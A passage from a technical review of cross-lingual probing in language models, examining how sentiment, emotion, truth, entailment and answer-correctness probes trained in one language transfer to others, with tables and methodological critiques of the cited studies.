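The two English vectors do nearly as well on Fiction4, which is 44% Danish, as the vector from Fiction4 itself. These correlations pool the two languages, but they still limit how badly the English vectors can have done on Danish. If the scores have the same average and spread in both languages, the pooled correlation is roughly the average of the two languages' correlations, weighted by number of sentences. If the EmoBank vector's correlation were 0.66 on the English part and zero on the Danish part, the pooled correlation would be about 0.37, but it is actually 0.65. Even if the English correlation were 0.70, the Danish correlation would have to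 be about 0.59 to produce that result.

The estimate depends on that assumption. If raters found the Danish hymns happier overall than Plath's poems, and the vector gave Danish sentences higher scores, the pooled correlation would rise even if the vector didn't detect differences in sentiment among the Danish sentences. Separate correlations for the two languages would show whether it does. English and Danish are also closely related, and Lyngbaek and colleagues note that transfer to more distant languages remains untested.

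### Why the line bends

A probe with a single direction assumes that sentiment runs along a straight line, with neutral text in the middle. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested this by locating the average neutral sentence. They took the vector from the negative average to the neutral one, v_nn, and removed the part that lies along the sentiment direction v:

remainder = v_nn − (v_nn·v) v

The remainder is not zero in Fiction4, as it would be if the averages of the negative, neutral and positive sentences lay on a straight line, because these averages form a triangle. The sentences themselves fill a curved region, which is the "banana" in the title.

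Probes for the same concept in the same language can point in different directions if the averages for negative, neutral and positive sentences don't lie on a straight line. Suppose these averages are (−1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0), respectively. The direction from negative to positive is (1, 0), and it still ranks the three correctly, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. But a probe trained on negative against neutral sentences would find the direction (1, 0.5), and one trained on neutral against positive sentences would find (1, −0.5). Each has a cosine of 0.89 with the negative-to-positive direction, and their cosine with each other is only 0.6. A researcher who trained an English probe on good against mediocre reviews, and a Danish one on good against terrible reviews, could therefore mistake this bend for a difference between English and Danish.

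Tigges and colleagues describe something similar in generative models. Besides the sentiment direction, they found a second direction that corresponds to emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If positive and negative text both lie further along that second direction than neutral text does, the averages for the three kinds of text will form a triangle in these models too.

### Emotions in six languages

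Sentiment is one dimension of emotion, and Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for representations of emotion in LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 (base and instruction-tuned versions of each) and Ministral-8B, all generative models. They used synthetic text made by rewriting neutral sentences to express different emotions. The text appears to be in English, since they report English readability scores for it. They averaged the activations over each passage and used the same mathematics as principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most. The first direction resembles sentiment, with happiness and excitement towards one end and anger and fear towards the other.

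They then took text that people had written and labelled in English, Spanish, Italian, French, German and Hindi, and compared the average activation for each emotion with its synthetic counterpart. In the base version of LLaMA, the cosine between the two averaged 0.84 both for English and for the other languages. In Ministral, it averaged 0.94 for English and 0.93 for the others. Cosines this high are only informative if different emotions have clearly lower cosines with each other, because all of a model's activations may share a large common part.

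As a control, Reichman and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned LLaMA on school mathematics problems, which have little emotional content. They used a ratio to compare the distances between activations with the corresponding distances in the synthetic text, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average ratio was 29 for the mathematics problems and 1.01 for the non-English emotion datasets, but the second average excludes datasets with very high distortion.

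They also trained linear classifiers to identify the emotion from activations projected into the synthetic subspace. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each dataset.

| Text | LLaMA base | LLaMA instruct | OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 instruct | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit comments | 52 | 42 | 48 | 49 | 40 |
| English tweets (CARER) | 35 | 58 | 61 | 65 | 49 |
| English headlines | 46 | 49 | 60 | 61 | 55 |
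| English tweets (EmoEvent) | 55 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Spanish tweets (EmoEvent) | 50 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Italian online comments | 46 | 57 | 58 | 56 | 66 |
| French texts for children | 39 | 60 | 59 | 62 | 57 |
| German plays, 18th–19th century | 29 | 43 | 44 | 43 | 45 |
| Hindi short stories | 36 | 55 | 51 | 53 | 45 |

These figures can't count as transfer from English to other languages, because the description of the classifiers doesn't specify which language's labels were used to train them. The subspace seems to come from English, but a classifier trained on Hindi labels within that subspace would still be a Hindi probe, only restricted to the English directions. Its success would show that those directions retain some information about emotion in Hindi, but not that the emotions lie in the same places along them in both languages.

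The German plays score low in every model, and lowest of all in the base version of LLaMA. Their old theatrical dialogue is a more plausible cause than the German language, since English truth probes did well on modern German statements. The Hindi results are harder to interpret, because Hindi scores 36% in the base version of LLaMA but 55% in the instruction-tuned version, where it beats three of the four English datasets. The datasets also differ in genre, annotators and mix of emotions, so a low score may not be due to language at all.

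The EmoEvent tweets allow the closest comparison, because the English and Spanish parts belong to the same collection. In the base version of LLaMA, the score for Spanish is only 5 points lower than for English. In the other four models, both scores are exactly 11%, the rate expected from guessing among nine emotions, so something in the setup probably failed for this collection. These scores also distort the averages. For the base version of OLMo 2, Reichman and colleagues report averages of 42% for English and 45% for the other languages. Without EmoEvent, the figures in the table average about 56% for English and 53% for the other languages.

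Their steering experiment tests whether changing activations within the same subspace changes how the model labels a text. They trained a small network to shift the activations so that the model, when prompted, would name a chosen emotion, with a penalty for moving them far from their original values. Averaged over emotions, the share of passages for which LLaMA named the chosen emotion rose from 9% to 83% in English and from 8% to 84% in the other languages. For the German plays, on which the probes had scored poorly, it rose from 5% to 86%. For Hindi, it rose from 7% to 67% in LLaMA and from 11% to 46% in Ministral.

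Part of the Hindi shortfall may be due to tuning. Steering LLaMA towards fear in the Hindi stories at first succeeded for only 33% of passages. Doubling the margin by which the chosen emotion had to beat the others in the training objective raised this to 100%. Removing the network's non-linear step made results much worse in all three cases re-tested, and the success rate for Hindi fear fell to 1%. This intervention therefore differs from adding one fixed English direction.

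### Word ratings in English and Chinese

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, trained on one language and tested on another in generative models. They used human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is) for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words.

They ran each word through Gemma2-9B or Llama3-8B and passed the activation to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing. They then trained LightGBM to predict the human rating from the features. LightGBM combines many decision trees, so it isn't a linear probe and has no concept direction. They trained it on English words and applied it to Chinese ones, and the reverse, using only words that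 appear in both collections.

The predictions worked in both directions, though less well than within a language. The size of the drop appears only in a chart. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, which is consistent with results from sentence embeddings, where concept vector projection correlated with human ratings in EmoBank at 0.71 for valence and 0.36 for arousal.

Wu and colleagues also examined which features account for the transfer. For each language, they collected the features that respond to words associated with 26 emotions. The features on both the English and Chinese lists predicted ratings about as well as the full set, while those that were on neither list predicted them significantly worse. Making the Chinese list required Chinese emotion words, so a predictor restricted to the shared features relies on some information from the target language. The predictor that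 used all features and was trained on English ratings also transferred, without using that information.

English and Chinese use different scripts, which rules out the shared spellings that complicate the French example. Translation may still have made the test easier, since Wu and colleagues don't mention excluding the English translations of Chinese test words from the training data. If the model gives *joy* and its Chinese equivalent similar features, the predictor can rate the Chinese word correctly just by reproducing the rating for *joy*. That would be evidence of shared word meanings, but weaker evidence of a general scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

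The drop between languages may also come partly from differences between the human raters. Chinese and English speakers sometimes rate a word and its translation differently, and a predictor trained on Chinese ratings can learn the Chinese raters' habits. Improving the model's representations would not remove this part of the drop.

### Sentiment and truth as targets

True and false statements don't raise this problem, because translation preserves truth values. But truth looks harder to transfer than sentiment in another respect. A probe can classify the sentiment of many sentences by detecting words like *terrible*, which is negative in most sentences, whereas no individual word in "The city of Baghdad is in China" signals that the statement is false. To distinguish it from the true version, the model must have learned where Baghdad is and be able to retrieve that fact when processing a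 sentence in the test language.

Some sentiment depends on more than single words. Tigges and colleagues followed words such as *doubt* in 27 negated phrases through GPT2-small. Between the first layer and the tenth, the word moved to the opposite side of the K-means direction in 96% of the phrases, as it should for "Don't doubt it". Sentiment also collects at punctuation. Tigges and colleagues took a set of reviews containing commas, all of which Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%, and removing it at every token lowered accuracy to 62%. A sentence-level probe can therefore detect sentiment at a token that has none of its own, much as a truth probe uses a statement's final full stop. A probe also needs more than vocabulary for literary texts, which often convey a mood through concrete description with few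 emotional words.

The contrast leads to two predictions, and the first is fairly safe. In a language the model handles poorly, the sentiment signal should be stronger than the truth signal, because a model probably needs less text to learn the common words for *good* and *bad* than to learn thousands of facts, or to connect facts it learned in English with names in another script. A sentiment probe trained in that language should then still work where a truth probe trained in it performs poorly, and the truth probe would be failing because the signal is weak, as in Case C.

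It is much less certain that sentiment also has the smaller transfer gap. A model could learn the sentiment of Hindi words from Hindi text alone and store it along a different direction from English sentiment. A probe trained on Hindi would then work very well, while one transferred from English would work poorly, as in Case B. Truthfulness might even be more likely than sentiment to share a direction across languages. If a model stores Baghdad's location once and retrieves it for any language, then whatever marks the statement as true may also be common to those languages.

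None of the studies described so far tests either prediction. The sentiment results are rank correlations from an embedding model, emotion labels from probes whose training is unclear, and word ratings from decision trees, while the German truth result is an accuracy on LLaMA3-8B. These measures aren't comparable, so they don't show which concept transfers better. The probes for opinions about hotels don't show this either, because researchers trained them separately in each of 16 languages.

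A direct test would train sentiment and truthfulness probes on English at the same layer of the same generative model, then compare them on translated items with probes trained in each target language. In languages such as German, where the model has learned the facts, both target-language probes should score well, and any difference between the two transfer gaps would reflect how the model represents the concepts. In Hindi or Thai, the target-language scores would show how much of the difference comes from missing knowledge. The sentiment items should include some without emotional words, such as "The battery lasted twenty minutes". If the English probe fails on those but succeeds on "The battery was terrible", it is mostly transferring vocabulary.

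## What do probes trained separately in each language find?

If a probe trained on Tamil does no better in Tamil than an English-trained probe, as in Case C, the English-trained probe's poor score is little evidence about whether the two languages share a direction. The Tamil probe is a good reference only if it had enough labelled examples, because with few, even a transferred probe may beat it. It therefore makes sense to check own-language scores, and how researchers obtained them, before judging transfer.

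### City and hotel probes in sixteen languages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes in 16 languages on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and two of Google's Gemma. For truth they used the 1,496 statements in the Cities dataset, and for sentiment 1,000 hotel reviews from a collection built for research on fake reviews. They translated both from English into the other 15 languages with Google Translate. For each language and layer, they trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation, using 80% of the items, and tested it on the other 20% in the same language.

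Li and colleagues compared each language's probe with the English one, but they never applied an English probe to another language, so the study is not a transfer experiment. All the accuracies below, for a selection of languages on Cities, come from probes trained and tested in the same language.

| Language | Qwen-0.5B | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-7B | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
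| German | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Indonesian | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Turkmen | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Burmese | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Oriya | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

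Li and colleagues class nine of the 16 languages as low-resource. The probes for these nine average 0.72 in Gemma-7B, 0.57 in Gemma-2B and 0.51 in Qwen-7B, so the result depends heavily on the model. An English-trained probe would have almost no chance of succeeding on Hindi in Qwen-7B, where the Hindi probe scores 0.50. It would be worth testing an English-trained probe on Hindi in Gemma-7B, where the Hindi probe scores 0.76.

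The amount of training text doesn't explain the whole pattern. Chinese and Russian both have plenty, yet probes on Qwen-7B score 0.88 in those languages and 0.97 in Indonesian. Script may be part of the reason. Most city names look the same in Indonesian or German as in English, but Russian and Chinese translations have to spell them in another script. Google Translate may choose an unusual or wrong form for less famous cities. The lower scores would then be due to the test items rather than how the model represents truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation may have added noise.

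Their prompt is also odd, because before each statement about a city it has the instruction "Judge the statement is Positive or Negative", translated into the statement's language. "The city of Lyon is in France" is true, but it isn't positive or negative in any ordinary sense, and the Hawaiian version of the instruction is roughly to judge whether the statement is good or not good. The probe's labels are still true and false, so its accuracy still measures information about truth. But the instruction can affect how the model processes everything after it. The last token may carry less information about truth when the instruction is about positivity than when it is about truth, and the size of this effect could differ between languages.

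The hotel accuracies appear only in charts. Li and colleagues describe the same general pattern there, with better-resourced languages scoring higher.

### Scores below chance

The Burmese score of 0.33 in Qwen-0.5B is too low to be explained by guessing, which would nearly always score between 0.44 and 0.56 on a test set of about 300 statements. A probe that is wrong two times out of three must have picked up something related to the labels and applied it the wrong way round. Scores below 0.5 are common for low-resource languages in the three Qwen models, making up 21 of the 27.

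Li and colleagues don't discuss these scores, but the construction of Cities suggests an explanation. Every city appears in a pair of statements, a true one with the right country and a false one with a wrong country. A random split would leave about four in five test statements with their twin in the training set. If a probe can recognise city names but can't detect truth, training on the true statement about Baghdad will teach it to call statements about Baghdad true, and it will then mislabel the false one. A probe that always copied the twin's label would be wrong on every test statement with a twin in the training set and right on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 10%. To score 0.33, it would need to copy the label for a little over 40% of the statements with a twin and guess the others.

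With about 1,200 training statements and 1,024 to 4,096 weights, such a probe can easily memorise names unless strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) prevents it. *How High Is 0.6?* reports a related case within English. A decoder that saw only the wording of Cities statements scored 0.35 on their negated versions, where a phrase that goes with "true" in training goes with "false" in the test.

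This remains an inference, because Li and colleagues give only the ratio of the split and may have kept the two statements about each city together. If it is right, their low scores understate how much information about truth the activations contain. When a probe learns something about both truth and names, the two will partly cancel, so the 0.54 for Oriya in Gemma-7B could hide a moderate signal. Transfer gaps would also be misleading, because an English-trained probe that scored at chance in Burmese would beat a Burmese-trained probe that scored 0.33 and appear to transfer better than perfectly. Putting both statements about a city on the same side of the split would remove the problem, because a probe with no information about truth would then score about 0.5.

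### How similar are the directions?

Li and colleagues also computed the cosine between each language's probe direction and the English one. For the hotel reviews in Qwen-1.8B, the cosines for German and French are above 0.6 at most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya mostly stay below 0.3. For the better-resourced languages, the cosine often peaks in the middle layers. They find similar patterns in the other models and on Cities, and suggest that the models may not learn deeper linguistic concepts effectively in all languages.

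A low cosine is weak evidence for this, because sampling noise can lower the cosine a lot, even between probes trained in the same language. In a mean-difference probe, the noise comes from the two class averages, which have some sampling error in every dimension. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, when one of the two sets of examples is redrawn at random, the total variance of the probe's direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of redrawn examples. This total is summed over all dimensions, so it can be large in a high-dimensional space even when the error in each dimension is tiny.

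Suppose that the noise in each of d dimensions is independent, with a standard deviation of 1, and that N training examples are split equally between the classes. Each class average then has a variance of 2/N per dimension, and their difference has a variance of 4/N. Over all dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 4d/N. If the true directions in two languages are identical, and the class means are a distance a apart in one language and b apart in the other, the cosine between the two fitted directions is about

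ab / √((a² + 4d/N)(b² + 4d/N))

Qwen-1.8B has d = 2,048 dimensions, and N = 800 is 80% of the hotel reviews, so 4d/N is 10.24. The table sets a to 4 for English, varies b for the other language, and assumes that both languages have exactly the same direction.

| Distance between class means, other language | Accuracy of its own probe | Cosine with the English probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 0.61 |
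| 2 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.23 |

Sampling noise and a weaker signal could thus produce a cosine of 0.6 for German and one below 0.3 for Tamil even if sentiment had the same direction in every language. The calculation doesn't show that this happened. Li and colleagues used logistic regression, and real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Probes trained on translations of the same reviews may also share some of their sampling error, which would raise the cosines.

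Splitting the data in half would show how much noise there is. A researcher would train one English probe on each half of the English reviews and take the cosine between them, then do the same for Tamil. The cosine between an English probe from one half and a Tamil probe from the other can then be corrected for noise:

corrected cosine = cos(English, Tamil) / √(cos(English, English′) × cos(Tamil, Tamil′))

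The prime marks the probe from the second half. If every probe in the example had 800 reviews, the second row would give 0.41/√(0.61 × 0.28), or about 1, which is correct for identical directions. If the true Tamil direction were rotated by 60 degrees, the result would be about 0.5. When two Tamil probes barely agree, the denominator is close to zero and the correction is unreliable, but the low agreement does show that the data are insufficient to compare the directions.

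Even a reliably low cosine wouldn't settle whether the English probe works in Tamil. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, describe running into this problem when they tried to explain why models judge facts less well outside English. In an earlier version of the study, they had proposed that the truth direction lies almost perpendicular to the direction from which the model reads off its answer. When they measured the angle on 570 claims, it was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English. Two random directions would give the same result, since their cosine has a standard deviation of only 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Nor does an angle near 90 degrees imply poor separation. How well a direction u separates two classes depends on

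u·t / σ

where t is the difference between the class means and σ is the spread of scores within a class. A cosine of 0.05 can be enough if t is long and σ is small.

### Entailment in four languages

In *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Ramos Fernandez (2026) measured in one experiment how well probes scored in the language they were trained on, how well they transferred to other languages, and how similar their weights were. The concept was entailment. Each probe classified whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress" follows from "A woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head".

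Ramos Fernandez compared Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers filtered out non-English text, with Tiny Aya Global, a smaller model trained on many languages. English makes up 13.8% of Aya's training data, and Spanish, Dutch and Japanese each make up 1.6% to 1.8%. The data for the probes are 9,840 sentence pairs from SICK, an English dataset, and their translations into Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. Each probe had 4,439 training pairs, over five times as many as Li and colleagues used for each of their hotel probes.

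He also prompted both models to name the relation. The table compares their answers with those of probes at the final layer. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three labels and averages the results. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the most common label would score about 0.25.

| Language | Olmo, answers | Olmo, probe | Aya, answers | Aya, probe |
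|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Olmo's Japanese answers score worse than always guessing the same label, yet a probe trained on its Japanese activations does as well as one trained on its Dutch activations. Part of this gap arises because the probe learned the task from thousands of labelled examples, while the model had to understand an instruction and produce the right word. Olmo gave no usable label for 125 of the 4,906 Japanese test pairs, but the score excludes these, so they don't explain the low score.

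Ramos Fernandez used a control task to check how much a probe could achieve without any information about entailment. He gave every noun a random label and assigned each sentence pair the label of its first noun, so a probe could learn the task by recognising nouns. Selectivity is the entailment probe's score minus the control probe's score. In Olmo's first layers it was about −0.2, because nouns were easier to detect there than entailment. It became positive at around layers 10 to 12 in both models. At Olmo's final layer it was 0.26 for English, 0.22 for Spanish, 0.16 for Dutch and 0.14 for Japanese. In Aya, all four languages ended between about 0.14 and 0.16.

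Selectivity doesn't rule out every shortcut. In the Japanese data, the two sentences share on average 60% of their distinct words when one follows from the other, 55% when they contradict each other, and only 27% when they are unrelated. Negation words are also more common in contradictions. A model that understood very little Japanese might still encode word overlap and the presence of negation, and a probe could classify many pairs correctly from those two cues. The control task doesn't involve either cue, so subtracting its score doesn't remove their contribution. Olmo's 0.82 in Japanese is therefore weaker evidence of a representation of entailment than it first appears.

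When Ramos Fernandez applied the probes to other languages without retraining, those from Olmo's middle layers transferred best overall. English probes worked better on Spanish than on Dutch, and Spanish and Dutch probes worked well on each other's language. No other language's probe worked well on Japanese, although Japanese probes from the middle layers worked well on the other three. Ramos Fernandez suggests that English, Spanish and Dutch probes rely partly on features that these languages share, such as similar words in the same script, and that Japanese probes must rely on more general ones. The asymmetry may also come partly from the labels, because the Japanese translators had the pairs relabelled and 13% of the labels changed. Repeating the analysis with the original labels made little difference overall, but Olmo's Japanese probes then transferred less well.

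Transfer in Aya varied erratically between layers and was often worse than always guessing the most common label. Two passes of retraining on the new language fixed most of this, while the cosine between the old and new weights stayed above 0.998. Such a small change seems unlikely to correct a large difference in direction, but it could correct an offset (Case A). At a cosine of 0.998, the new weights can include a component perpendicular to the original weights and about 6% as long. If the mean activations of two languages were 50 noise standard deviations apart in that perpendicular direction, the change would shift every score by about three standard deviations. Subtracting each language's mean before applying the original probe would test this explanation.

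Finally, Ramos Fernandez compared the weights of probes trained independently in each language. Among English, Spanish and Dutch, the cosines peaked in the middle layers at about 0.7 to 0.8, and those involving Japanese peaked at about 0.6. He points out that the datasets are translations of one another, so the probes may have similar weights because the model represents the meaning of translated sentences similarly, regardless of how it represents entailment. The control probes were trained on the same translated pairs, again with matching labels across languages, but in Olmo their cosines stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Parallel data alone evidently doesn't make probe weights similar, though nouns may differ more between languages than the rest of a sentence's meaning does. The thesis doesn't report a cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of English, so it's unclear how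 much sampling noise lowers the cosines between languages.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

Ahmad and colleagues measured the same difference between probes and answers for factual claims, in more languages and models. They used 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The templates they list are encyclopedic and account for all 1,500 claims, although they describe the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Nearly three quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

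Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models from 3 to 70 billion parameters whether each claim was true, and scored each answer by how much more strongly the model favoured "TRUE" than "FALSE" as its next word. They also trained a probe in each language on 750 of the claims, then tested the probes and the models' answers on the other 750, using the same split in all eight languages. They report results from the probe's best layer for each language, which may slightly overstate how well the probes perform.

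The most striking case is Arabic in Llama-3B, where the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the Arabic probe reached 0.871. There was therefore more for an English-trained probe to find in Arabic than one would expect from the model's answers alone.

On average, the answers scored 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, while the probes scored 0.935 and 0.910. Ahmad and colleagues split the 0.046 gap between English and other answers into two parts. The first, 0.026, is the difference between the English and non-English probes, which they interpret as weaker information in the activations. The second, 0.021, is how much further the answers fall below the probes in other languages than in English. The table gives the same split for each model, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

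| Model | English lead in answers | English lead in probes | Extra loss in answering outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |

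The averages hide large differences between models, with most of the extra loss coming from the two smallest. The extra loss is almost zero in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and negative in DeepSeek-67B, meaning that its answers lose less relative to the probe outside English than in English. The claim that models know more than they express in other languages therefore holds best for small models. It also depends on the probes being reliable, and they could have learned from their 750 labelled examples that certain words, such as the names of widely spoken official languages, tend to appear in true claims.

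In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on probes, Ahmad and colleagues change the activations while the model runs, using a method called RoSh. At up to three layers, it subtracts the language's mean activation, rotates the result and adds the English mean. They use labels to choose the layers, but not to find the rotation, which is the one that best maps 750 claims onto their English versions. Across the eight models, RoSh raised the average AUROC of non-English answers from 0.823 to 0.859. For Arabic in Llama-3B, the AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.841.

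A shift followed by a rotation can be undone exactly, so it neither adds nor removes information about which claims are true. The improvement must therefore come from information that the activations already contained but the later layers used poorly. It also depends on fitting the rotation to matching translations. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted it to mismatched claims, the AUROC dropped to 0.621, compared with an average of 0.820 for the unmodified models. In the same controls, the shift alone reached 0.834, the rotation alone 0.844 and both together 0.853. These gains suggest that languages differ in both offset and orientation, as in Cases A and B. But the rotation aligns the whole activation and the later layers are non-linear, so the experiment doesn't measure the angle between the truth directions of two languages.

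None of the eight languages has as little text as Oriya or Burmese, so the probe scores don't contradict the low scores Li and colleagues found. For Basque, a language with fewer resources, there is good evidence about models' answers but none about their activations. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They used a fine-tuned model to judge the answers of six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. The average share of truthful answers was 76.5% in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque. Repeating the test with machine translations changed each average by about one point or less. That is mildly reassuring for studies that rely on machine translation, but their translator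 was a strong language model, and Google Translate's Oriya may well be worse than that model's Basque.

The Basque result could reflect missing knowledge or knowledge that the models fail to express. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also tested the base versions of the six models, before instruction tuning. When asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all of them answered that you get two earthworms. A Basque probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to other questions could show whether their activations still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

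## How much accuracy is lost in lower-resource languages, and can it be recovered?

The most complete transfer tests use tasks that are related to, but different from, classifying statements as true or false. Their probes detect whether a question rests on a true premise, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether an answer is faithful to a passage the model was given.

Results for premises, correctness and faithfulness are indirect evidence about truth probes, because each target differs from the truth of a statement. Premises are the closest. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" presupposes, without asserting it, the false claim that Google released ChatGPT, and translating the question doesn't change its label, just as with statements. Correctness depends on the model as well as the world. If a model names the right capital in English and the wrong one in Khmer, the same question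 gets different labels in the two languages, and the share of correct answers differs too. Faithfulness requires no knowledge of the world, since an answer can faithfully repeat a false passage.

### From English to Khmer

Xiao and colleagues tested whether classifiers that separate true from false premises transfer between languages. Annotators reversed the premise of each English question in the FreshQA dataset, so a question that links ChatGPT to Google also appears with OpenAI in Google's place. GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. For every language and layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the last token of the question and applied it unchanged to the other seven languages. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and larger Qwen models showed the same patterns.

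At layer 19 of 28, where transfer worked best in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Khmer is an extreme case, because probes from every language transferred worst to it. Averaged over languages, probes scored 86.8% in the language they were trained on and 84.0% when transferred to another, a gap of 2.8 points.

The model's own answers lose far more accuracy than the probes do. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B responded correctly to 31% of questions with false premises in English, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao. A hint that the premise might be false raised these figures to 42%, 12% and 2%.

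Khmer-trained probes, in contrast, transferred well and scored consistently across languages. Xiao and colleagues infer that the features separating the classes in lower-resource languages also exist in the activations for higher-resource ones, but not the reverse. This may be right, but a weaker signal in Khmer could produce much of the same asymmetry. In Case C, training in either language gives the same probe, which scores 98% in English and 69% in the other language. Its accuracy therefore falls when it is transferred from English and rises when it is transferred to English, even though there is no transfer gap in either direction. Comparing a probe's scores with its score in its training language can thus show an asymmetry even when the features have none.

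### Ranking and calibration in six languages

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a probe can predict that a model's answer is correct. Their probe applies a logistic regression to a weighted average of the activations from all layers:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

The layer weights α are positive, add up to 1, and are learned together with the regression's weights and constant. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the languages were English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The questions were factual questions with human translations from MKQA and exam questions from Global-MMLU that work without answer options. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

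Most of their analysis uses French as the training language, but they also trained probes on English. The table gives the AUROC of the English-trained probes at the last token of the answer, with the transfer gap in brackets.

| Test language | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU | Qwen, MKQA | Qwen, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| French | 0.76 (0.06) | 0.74 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.05) | 0.80 (−0.02) |
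| Spanish | 0.74 (0.07) | 0.74 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.00) |
| Polish | 0.72 (0.07) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.74 (0.08) | 0.76 (0.03) |
| Russian | 0.74 (0.09) | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.77 (0.03) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.16) | 0.71 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.09) | 0.76 (0.03) |

Averaged over the four columns, the gap grows from about 0.03 in French to 0.04 in Spanish, 0.06 in Polish, 0.07 in Russian and 0.075 in Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues also report that performance declines with linguistic distance for their French-trained probes. Individual results are much less regular, particularly in Japanese. On Japanese MKQA, the English-trained probe has a gap of 0.16 in Llama and 0.09 in Qwen, while the French-trained probe has a gap of 0.03 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The better source language for Japanese therefore changes with the model, which linguistic distance can't explain.

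A simpler method that needs no probe sometimes does better than the trained probes. Scoring each answer by the average log-probability Qwen assigned to its words gave an AUROC of 0.81 on the Japanese MKQA questions, compared with 0.78 for the English-trained probe and 0.64 for the French-trained one.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers. Calibration error, the average distance between predicted and observed success rates, doesn't follow linguistic distance the way AUROC does. Kyriakou and colleagues find that it depends more on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages.

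The reason is that a probability combines evidence from the activation with the share of answers that are correct overall:

log-odds of a correct answer = log(evidence ratio) + log(p/(1 − p))

The probability that an answer is correct, given its activation, depends on the model's overall accuracy and on the evidence ratio, which is how much more common that activation is among correct answers than among incorrect ones. A probe trained on English has the model's English accuracy built into its constant term. Llama answered 38% of the MKQA questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. If nothing else changed, the log-odds for every Japanese answer should be 1.33 lower, and an answer the English probe rates at 50% would have a 21% chance of being correct. The ranking would not change, because the correction is the same for every answer.

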